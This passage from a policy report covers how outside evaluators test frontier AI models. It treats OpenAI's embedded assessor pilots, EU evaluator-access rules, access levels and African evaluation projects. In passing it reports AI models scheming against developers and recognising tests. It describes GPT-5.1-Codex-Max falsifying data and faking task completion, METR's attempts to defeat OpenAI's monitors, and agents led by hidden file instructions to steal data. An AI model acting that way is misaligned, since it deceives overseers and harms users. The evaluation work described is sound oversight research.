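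The argument about procedures is the hardest to answer, because testing a finished model cannot show how a company supervised it six months earlier. The argument that models may recognise tests is a weaker case for embedding, because a model may recognise insiders' tests too. But insiders can also read records of the model's ordinary work, when it has less reason to suspect a test.

### What each assessor will study

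| Assessor | Main question | What OpenAI opens | Length | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff | Four months | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behaviour that its own checks missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | First phase covers one run | The public, after any redactions |
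| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? | A few models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | The public; a board committee gets the full version |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals | No end date given | OpenAI's researchers |

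Apollo's plan follows four claims it published on October 1 in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make all four confidently before it can safely continue: that training didn't reward the model for undermining its developers, that strong tests don't provoke the model into trying to, that the model has never tried to during use inside the company, and that its reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo's first report will cover the claim about training, and its second will cover the other three. The claim about internal use will be the hardest to confirm, because a single transcript could disprove it even after any number of harmless ones.

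Apollo is sending six people, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they all work full-time, they will do 24 person-months of work, nearly four times as much as METR's staff did for their November study at Anthropic. Apollo therefore has enough people for a serious investigation if OpenAI gives them enough material to examine.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's system rewards the attempts that score well, which can teach the model to cheat. METR can choose what to look for in the run, search the transcripts and design its own experiments on the checkpoints. METR also recently tried to defeat some of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, and it has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI to assess those monitoring systems again.

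Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will mainly examine the tests that OpenAI runs on a model late in its training. This is useful because OpenAI relies on such tests when it argues that a model is safe, and a good score is weak evidence of safety if the tests miss deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can also run some of its own tests, and that it will report which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

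Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. OpenAI has promised Apollo tools and computing power. It may also be paying Apollo and Goodfire, since it said in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside testers. Apollo's finances matter because OpenAI had earlier listed evaluators that had no material commercial dependence on the company, and Apollo was not on the list.

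### From an agreed question to a published finding

The assessor and OpenAI first agree on the scope of the assessment. OpenAI then reviews the people the assessor wants to send. In Transluce's case, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These grounds are reasonable, although a company could define a conflict of interest broadly enough to exclude a known critic.

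The assessors work on OpenAI's premises, so the company doesn't have to hand over copies of secret material. Apollo's staff can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance and can ask to talk to others. If an employee who hasn't been approved approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact, or establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

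The attestation rule is sensible because the engineer might be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it says. But the rule works best for facts that are recorded in writing. If the engineer says that a manager dismissed a safety warning in a meeting, there may be no record of it, and OpenAI would have to confirm something that embarrasses it.

OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for confidential material to be removed, including the evidence behind a conclusion. But Apollo's terms don't allow a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask for a delay, which makes sense when a report describes a weakness that somebody could exploit before OpenAI fixes it.

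Transluce's agreement has a stricter limit. Its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management would see them. The main argument for embedding evaluators is that models can be dangerous before release, but the publication ban keeps the public from learning what evaluators find in those models.

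The same committee hears disputes. Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the disagreement to executives and the committee, or go to the committee directly if that isn't enough. Transluce can therefore appeal to someone other than the people whose work it is checking, which few arrangements for outside researchers allow.

The protocols also require disclosure of conflicts and include cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between jobs that could conflict. Without a cooling-off period, an assessor could review OpenAI's monitoring in January and join the team that runs it in February, and might write a gentler review with that job in mind.

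### The right to explain what is missing

Apollo insisted on "meta-transparency", its term for being able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Suppose Apollo reported that it found no sign of training that rewarded subversion, but OpenAI had withheld the records for half the run. Apollo could tell readers that it had checked only half the records, even if they couldn't find out what was in the rest. Otherwise, they would assume that the finding covered the whole run.

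This improves on OpenAI's older contracts, whose terms were confidential. Transluce has a similar right and will document its conditions using the AEF-1 standard.

Apollo was publicly complaining about its access by early December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

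Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the agreement. OpenAI publicly promised Apollo "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage, and it could read those words narrowly without breaking its promise. But Apollo's four claims concern testing and internal use as well as training, and nobody could check all of them from one part of one model's training. Apollo and OpenAI evidently left enough of the scope unsettled that they disagreed about it within three weeks.

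The dispute also shows that Apollo's right can prompt readers of the eventual reports to ask how much Apollo saw, but can't make OpenAI open another file.

### Three dismissals

The background to the rules about talking to staff includes an October 1 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

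OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It called the conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it didn't give details or link the dismissals to METR.

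The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Their accounts of the reasons OpenAI gave them differ. Korbak says OpenAI verbally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

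These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have been talking to METR as the job required and still have passed on something that OpenAI's rules didn't allow. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that happened without seeing the rules, the messages or the investigation's findings. OpenAI's duty of confidentiality to its former employees may explain some of its silence, but the most serious charge remains unanswered.

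Whatever the real reason METR's main contact lost his job, an engineer who believes it was for talking to METR will think carefully before telling an assessor about a faulty monitor. The approved lists could help, because an engineer on the list knows that OpenAI permits the conversation. But they discourage everyone else, because an employee who isn't on the list and wants to report something to Apollo must accept that OpenAI will hear about the approach before the substantive conversation starts.

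The letter expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much more limited access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR within six weeks, so the first did not happen. Whether the second did depends on the comparison, because the assessors get more access than most evaluators had before the programme but much less than Altman promised.

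### No access to Slack

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx also objected that none of them could read Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable too.

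Both complaints are about finding things that nobody thought to look for. An assessor who asks for one monitor's records will learn about that monitor, but might learn from staff messages that engineers had been complaining for weeks about a different one. Interviews serve the same purpose, and Von Arx said they help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI can reasonably keep outsiders from reading some of its messages. A company's Slack contains trade secrets, legal advice and employees' complaints about their managers, and redacting material afterwards cannot make an assessor forget a rival's training recipe. But OpenAI could give assessors access to only the channels where staff discuss the training run or the monitors under assessment. Staff might then move their franker remarks elsewhere, though this would be inconvenient and leave gaps that an assessor might notice.

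OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, wrote that the company was opening some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But that doesn't explain why the assessors' access falls short of the "employee-like" access Altman promised. "Employee-like" is already a standard, since an employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without being limited to a list. Anthropic gave METR's team broad access without waiting for an industry standard.

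OpenAI could also have used existing proposals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least once a quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. It also recommends that the work cover at least how companies monitor their own AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots do fairly well on alignment, monitoring and escalation, but none of the four seems to focus mainly on agents' permissions. The pilots with fixed lengths are also far from continuous. Transluce's, for example, will last six weeks, including Christmas.

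A short pilot also makes it easy for OpenAI to end the access, because it can let the agreement expire without having to expel anyone or explain itself to journalists. An assessor that hopes for a second, longer agreement knows this while writing its first report. The assessors' influence may also be limited. None of the four can stop a training run, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

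### How OpenAI chose the four

OpenAI doesn't appear to have held an open call. The announcement came only 65 days after Altman's promise. That left little time to advertise, compare applicants and negotiate contracts, so groups that OpenAI already knew had an advantage.

Apollo Research and METR had both tested early versions of OpenAI's o3, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). METR had since reported on GPT-5 and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo had assessed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, among other OpenAI models. It had also collaborated with OpenAI on research, including a study of how well the company's training methods prevented models from scheming against their developers.

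That joint research is a closer tie than ordinary testing. If OpenAI uses methods that Apollo helped to refine, Apollo will partly be judging its own work. But the research also produced some unwelcome results, such as evidence that models came to favour their grader's preferences over their users' instructions during training. Apollo also found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data and pretended to have finished tasks. These findings and Apollo's complaint in December are decent evidence that it will criticise OpenAI when it sees reason to.

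Transluce is a less familiar partner, although it tested an early version of o3 in 2025. OpenAI didn't name it among the outside testers of GPT-5.5. Its inclusion suggests that a group can gain access without being one of the two or three evaluators that appear in every system card. How Transluce did so is unclear, because it describes the terms it negotiated but not how the negotiations began. A university group that wanted the same access wouldn't know whom to contact or what OpenAI would want to see.

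OpenAI can easily defend its choice of assessors on competence. Mowshowitz, who criticises the terms, calls all four good picks. An open call for the next phase would take OpenAI little effort and would show whether other competent groups exist. OpenAI could reserve one place for an organisation it has never worked with, and publish the requirements and the number of applicants.

### Goodfire

Goodfire's role is different enough that the word "assessor" is misleading. The company specialises in interpretability and will use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, find faults in them and improve alignment. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work goes on.

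Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. That seems right, and there is nothing wrong with it. If Goodfire finds a fault in the middle of a training run, OpenAI can fix it before the model is finished, whereas a public report might arrive months later. But customers and lawmakers who read that four independent assessors are checking OpenAI should count only three as independent, leaving out Goodfire.

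OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to Mowshowitz's account of a report in The Information, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, since it suggests that OpenAI's money wasn't its main aim. But the talks could resume, and an accounting firm negotiating its sale to a client couldn't credibly audit that client.

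Goodfire's work is also the part of the programme closest to the white-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors. OpenAI is evidently willing to let outsiders study its models' internals on its premises when the results go mostly to its own staff. It could let METR or Apollo read Goodfire's findings and say publicly whether the findings support OpenAI's account of the same training runs. METR and Apollo already have permission to be on site, so the material would not have to leave the building.

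## The European Union's rules on access for outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators themselves. In the European Union, a public code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), also affects who may test a model. Its safety and security chapter commits companies that sign to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models before release, and to give outsiders free access afterwards under published selection criteria.

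### A voluntary code and a binding law

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the EU's AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do widespread harm. A developer that signs can show it meets these duties by following the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, however. Developers that don't sign have to show they comply some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

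Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta declined to sign, and the Commission's list of signatories doesn't include Alibaba or DeepSeek. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

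Whether a company has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not reliably show how many outsiders test its models. Meta, which did not sign, had eight named outside testers for Muse Spark, while Anthropic, which signed, had one for Claude Opus 4.7.

The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have models capable enough to fall under it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. There are probably far too few qualified evaluators to test that many models.

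### Outside tests before release

Signatories promise to have outsiders test a model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with large cyberattacks; manipulation of large numbers of people; and loss of human control over the model. They can go without outside evaluators in two situations.

The first exception applies when the new model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process or was on sale before the code came out. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and the company must see no new way for it to cause harm. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship usually couldn't, because companies release flagships to outperform earlier models.

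The second exemption applies when the company looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. It has to start the search early, and the code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable is available, the company may go ahead but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release. This exemption is easier to abuse because the company itself judges who is qualified. But a shortage can also be real. METR turned down testing GPT-5.5 because it lacked staff.

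To qualify, evaluators must understand the danger they are testing for, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Both individuals and organisations can qualify, and the chapter does not require them to be based in Europe.

The company has to report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the company chose its evaluators, or why it used none, and describes the access they had. The AI Office sees the full report, except for any redactions that national security law requires. The public gets a summary at most, so if a company gave its evaluators only two days, the AI Office can find out but other researchers may not.

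### Free access after release

The second set of promises could help more researchers. After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- its chain of thought, if there is one;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

The exemption for models no more dangerous than an earlier one applies here too. Companies must publish their criteria for assessing applications, and may set stricter criteria for the version with fewer safeguards.

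This would solve several problems for the doctoral student who wants to measure how much a model helps with hacking. Her work concerns cyberattacks, one of the four dangers. She could find out whether the model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because its filters blocked it, and she wouldn't have to pay $4,000. A student who studies political bias or bad medical advice would have a weaker claim to access, because it is meant for studying systemic risks.

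Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing the results. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account, so the promise resembles both halves of the 2024 safe harbour proposal. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse other people's confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. Those rules can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would make the danger much worse.

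An evaluator admitted under the code could publish findings within weeks, even about a version of a model without safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI's contracts for testing before release could keep findings confidential until the company approved publication.

Before a model is released, a company can't store or analyse an evaluator's requests or the model's answers without permission. After release, it may do so only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it can't train its models on them without permission.

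These protections apply only to evaluators a company has accepted. If the student ran the same test from an ordinary account, the code wouldn't stop the company from suspending her. The code also doesn't give rejected applicants an appeal or guarantee accepted ones a minimum period of access.

### How much access is enough

Companies promise evaluators "adequate" access before release, including a view of the model's internals "as appropriate". The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't specify what access a company should provide. A company that offers an API for a week and one that opens the model's internals for two months could both call their access appropriate.

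One proposal describes access in three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The company's information covers training data, deployment, safeguards and its own test results. The proposal combines the three parts into levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
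| Use of the model | Queries, training checkpoints, a version without safety training, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Full access to internal signals and filters, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines |
| Training data | Topics left out, dangerous topics left in, subjects of safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents and how the company selected them |
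| Deployment | Standing instructions and tools given to the model | Non-public tool and sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, their design and how well they perform | Nothing further | Exact thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
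| Time | At least 20 business days | 20 business days or more | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the three standards in the glossary, with Level 1 as best practice, Level 2 as the state of the art and Level 3 as more innovative. They present Level 1 as the minimum under the code but warn that it may not be enough to comply. The code's introduction supports that warning, because it commits signatories to the view that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can rule out the risk. For a new flagship model, the code therefore seems more naturally read as requiring Level 2.

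One part of the access can't simply replace another. For example, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave is very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has read all the training data. But how useful each part is can depend on the others. Evaluators with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of test reports. Evaluators who can see output probabilities need fewer samples, so a short deadline limits them less.

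The proposal is weakest where it matches its levels to the code's standards. The glossary defines best practice as what developers already accept, yet Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get days rather than weeks, so few companies would meet the minimum time in Level 1. They base that minimum on the code's statement that at least 20 business days suits most tests. Their evidence that access to fine-tuning and output probabilities is state of the art comes partly from features OpenAI offered in 2023. But OpenAI's customers can't fine-tune GPT-6 Astra and probably can't see its output probabilities, which makes it harder to call such access established practice.

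Level 3 has become more realistic since January 2026, when they wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire study its models' internals, although Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

### The levels applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after signing the code. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test the model before release, compared with the four weeks in Level 1.

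The tests reached Level 1 at most on use of the model. Anthropic has said that outside evaluators use an API with settings that prevent it from keeping their data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This fits the code's rule on data, but such an API normally shows only a model's answers and perhaps its reasoning. The British institute also appears to have tested an early snapshot, so its results may not fully describe the model that customers got. There isn't enough public detail to grade the information Anthropic gave either tester.

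Overall, the evaluation falls below Level 1, and the lack of access affected what it could show. Apollo warned that the model's low rate of deception might partly reflect its ability to recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues think full transcripts of the company's own tests, which belong to Level 3, could help evaluators tell whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test.

This does not prove that Anthropic broke the code. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period, not as a minimum, and the Commission accepted that signatories might need time to put some measures in place. But evaluators had too little time in 2026, because they got two to three weeks with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or only 10 to 15 business days.

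### Leaks and staff time

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the two main drawbacks of deeper access, leaks and staff time. Like Casper and colleagues, they recommend supervised rooms and confidentiality agreements to prevent leaks, and they add document controls used in other industries. For example, a company could let an evaluator read reports of its internal tests on dangerous viruses through a temporary account that opens only the relevant files, records what the evaluator reads and shuts off on an agreed date.

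These measures seem adequate for Level 2, which Charnock and colleagues call "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They are less convincing for Level 3. An evaluator with full access to a model's internal signals might reconstruct parts of the model, and a confidentiality agreement would do little to help a company whose methods had already reached a rival.

Companies could save staff time by using a common standard such as AEF-1, so that they don't negotiate every agreement from the beginning, and by appointing one employee to deal with evaluators. The common standard would probably help more, because a single contact makes the work better organised but doesn't reduce it much.

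Charnock and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty with longer tests. A model can change a great deal in four weeks, so evaluators who start early may test something quite different from the released version. The code's promise of access after release could help, because the same team could repeat its most important tests on the final model.

### What companies have done so far

By early December 2026, no leading signatory appeared to have published criteria for the applications that the code describes, or held an open call for evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for embedded evaluators apply only to partners it selects, and its free research credits don't cover versions with fewer safeguards. A student therefore has no form for requesting the free access that the code promises.

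OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it follows the code. Its one-paragraph section on outside experts begins, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts," whereas the code's signatories promised that they *will* use independent evaluators unless an exemption applies. The section gives no selection criteria and does not mention free access after release.

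OpenAI's conduct is better than this wording suggests, since seven outside organisations tested GPT-5.5. The AI Office may also have a fuller version of the framework, but a private version wouldn't satisfy the promise to publish criteria, because applicants couldn't read it. OpenAI could have followed the sample framework that METR (2025) published for any company to copy, which has a separate section on independent evaluators after a model's release.

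xAI and Mistral have a worse record. Both signed, but the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists no named outside testers for either. They may have used evaluators without naming them or relied on an exemption, and only the AI Office can check.

No evaluator seems to have publicly complained that a company broke the code, either. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI, for example, is about the scope of their own agreement. The absence of complaints isn't reassuring, because applicants have had no published criteria to apply under, and so no refusals to complain about.

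A year after the code came out, the Commission was still deciding who counts as a suitable evaluator. In June 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications, planned for July 15, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published any requirements since. At a meeting with signatories on July 17, the AI Office discussed how companies can learn about risks after release by analysing how people use their models. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) doesn't mention access for evaluators among the topics.

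If the AI Office decided that regular paid work for a company counts as financial dependence, some of the best-known and most active evaluators might no longer qualify as independent. If it took a looser view, a company could meet the independence requirement by using contractors that depend on its business.

### Evaluations by the Commission

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its right to examine models, including those of companies that didn't sign the code, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators whom companies choose. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two grounds. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether a company is obeying the AI Act, if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It may also investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A company that refuses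 access can face a fine.

The rules allow deeper access than any that outside evaluators have negotiated. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, lets the Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights, the systems that run it, and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission may require the company to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the evaluation. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market while it investigates a suspected breach.

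The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire evaluators under the EU's purchasing rules. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that the panel began in June with 60 members. A company can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but it can't veto the choice. The Commission can dismiss an expert who loses their independence, who fails to protect secrets or whom the company proves unsuitable.

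The Commission's use of outside experts is much closer to bank supervision than Anthropic's arrangement with METR is, because a public authority picks the examiners and the company can't dismiss them. But the experts work on the Commission's behalf and must keep what they learn confidential. A scientist who wants to choose what to study and publish the results would do better under the code, if companies opened applications as they promised.

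The Commission's test of independence could also reverse the advantage that established evaluators have elsewhere. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had over at least the previous 12 months with any AI company, not just the one under examination. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. Such agreements don't automatically rule an expert out, but a university group that has never worked for a developer would have less to explain. The group would still need security good enough to protect a company's secrets, though the regulation lets experts use another organisation's security arrangements.

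## African evaluators and the international joint tests

Most of the evaluators that developers invite or embed are American or British. Adan and colleagues looked mainly at evaluators in Africa and asked how much control those evaluators had over the tests they joined. In July 2025, for example, staff at Kenya's AI Safety Institute helped eight other government bodies test AI agents. The Kenyan staff wrote new tasks about fraud, marked answers in Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors, but there is no public record of them running a model.

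### Designing a test and controlling its resources

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power over an evaluation. Design authority covers what is tested, which harms count and how answers are scored. Someone who only contributes tasks or translations under rules set by others has partial design authority. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access the test needs. Combining the two gives four configurations.

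| | Controls the resources | Doesn't control the resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Designs the test** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Doesn't design the test** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The doctoral student who uses an ordinary API account to measure how much a model helps with hacking is an example of dependent innovation. She chooses every question, but the company can close her account. A "constrained" team controls its work but lacks the money or people to expand or continue it.

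### Twelve projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The team didn't publish figures on how often the coders disagreed.

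| Project | Design | Resources | Independence of African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test (Kenya's part) | External | External | None |
| Joint agent test (Kenya's part) | Partly African | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech, medical advice | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona, fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura, science and truthfulness | African | External | Partial |
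| AfroBench, 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench, 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| Qhala, critique of a medical benchmark | African | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African | None used | Analysis only |
| Lelapa AI, small language model | African | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI, speech recognition | African | African | High |
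| SAfriSenti, sentiment in tweets | African | African | High |

Adan and colleagues' main finding is that design authority alone never gave a team more than partial independence. They warn that the link between resources and independence is partly built into their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

The codebook defines partial independence as controlling design and publication while relying on resources that someone else can withdraw. A team without infrastructure authority relies on such resources by definition, so it could never have scored higher than partial independence. The result is also based on only three projects that ran models (Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench), all from Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages.

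The coding of the three Masakhane projects is also debatable. Adan and colleagues say they treat free credits from a provider as partial control. They did so for Lelapa, which used Microsoft's credits, but coded the Masakhane projects as having no control, perhaps because those projects also depended on companies' models. If all four had been coded alike, only the two projects that ran no models would remain under dependent innovation.

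The table is more useful as a description. Africans led the design of six projects that ran models, but only two of those teams fully controlled their resources. Computing power wasn't always the obstacle to a larger African role. The Barcelona team analysed scans from hospitals in five African countries on a single consumer graphics card. Its paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images but documents no African role in the design or analysis.

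METR would also score no higher than partial under this codebook, because Anthropic can end its access. Adan and colleagues plan to apply their framework to evaluators in rich countries, which would show how much of the pattern is specific to African evaluators rather than common to anyone who tests a closed model.

### Uhura and SAfriSenti

*Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models answered school science questions correctly and avoided common falsehoods in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers recruited professional translators through Masakhane, paid them more than the local living wage and had a coordinator for each language check the work. OpenAI funded the development of the datasets and provided API credits.

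All the models did better in English. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 99.5% of the science questions correctly in English and an average of 92.4% in the African languages. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 77.0%. These models are now long out of date. The team had free credits but still left o1-preview out of a follow-up experiment because it cost too much to run.

Adan and colleagues classify Uhura's design as African-led, which may overstate the role of African researchers. Three of its 14 authors worked at OpenAI, and only two listed African universities, although several of the others belonged to Masakhane. Bayes and colleagues, who created Uhura, also thank OpenAI staff for discussions that "helped shape our research direction." Both sets of questions were translated from English tests, which they acknowledge lean heavily towards American and European subjects. A Hausa speaker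 might care more about whether a model repeats a false rumour about a local vaccine campaign.

SAfriSenti needed much less from AI companies. *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced african languages using pre-trained language models* (Mabokela, Primus and Celik, 2025) describes a collection of 115,994 tweets in Sepedi, Setswana, Sesotho, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Software labelled many of them as positive, negative or neutral based on their emojis and wording, and three unpaid native speakers per language checked or corrected labels. The researchers then fine-tuned existing language models on the tweets. They had no dedicated funding and used university computers and some paid cloud services.

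No company could easily stop this work by withdrawing a model. But Mabokela and colleagues collected the tweets through Twitter's academic API, before the platform's new owner changed the rules in 2023. A team repeating the study on recent tweets would depend on a company for data, so SAfriSenti's high score for independence applies only to the data already collected.

Two of the authors who gave SAfriSenti that score work at the University of the Witwatersrand, as do two of SAfriSenti's authors. This isn't a strong reason for suspicion, because the score follows from the published rules. More importantly, neither of the two highly independent projects tested a leading closed model. Sunbird studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation. African teams can do valuable work of this kind without asking a developer, but they wouldn't learn from it whether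 the newest Claude or GPT model helps fraudsters in Nairobi.

### Kenya in the joint tests

An international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of agents in July 2025. For the February test, Kenya's staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. For the July test, they also designed tasks.

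The July test covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first two parts worked. An agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for sending payments. Some requests were openly harmful, while others were innocent but led the agent to open a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data. Human reviewers and two AI models then judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

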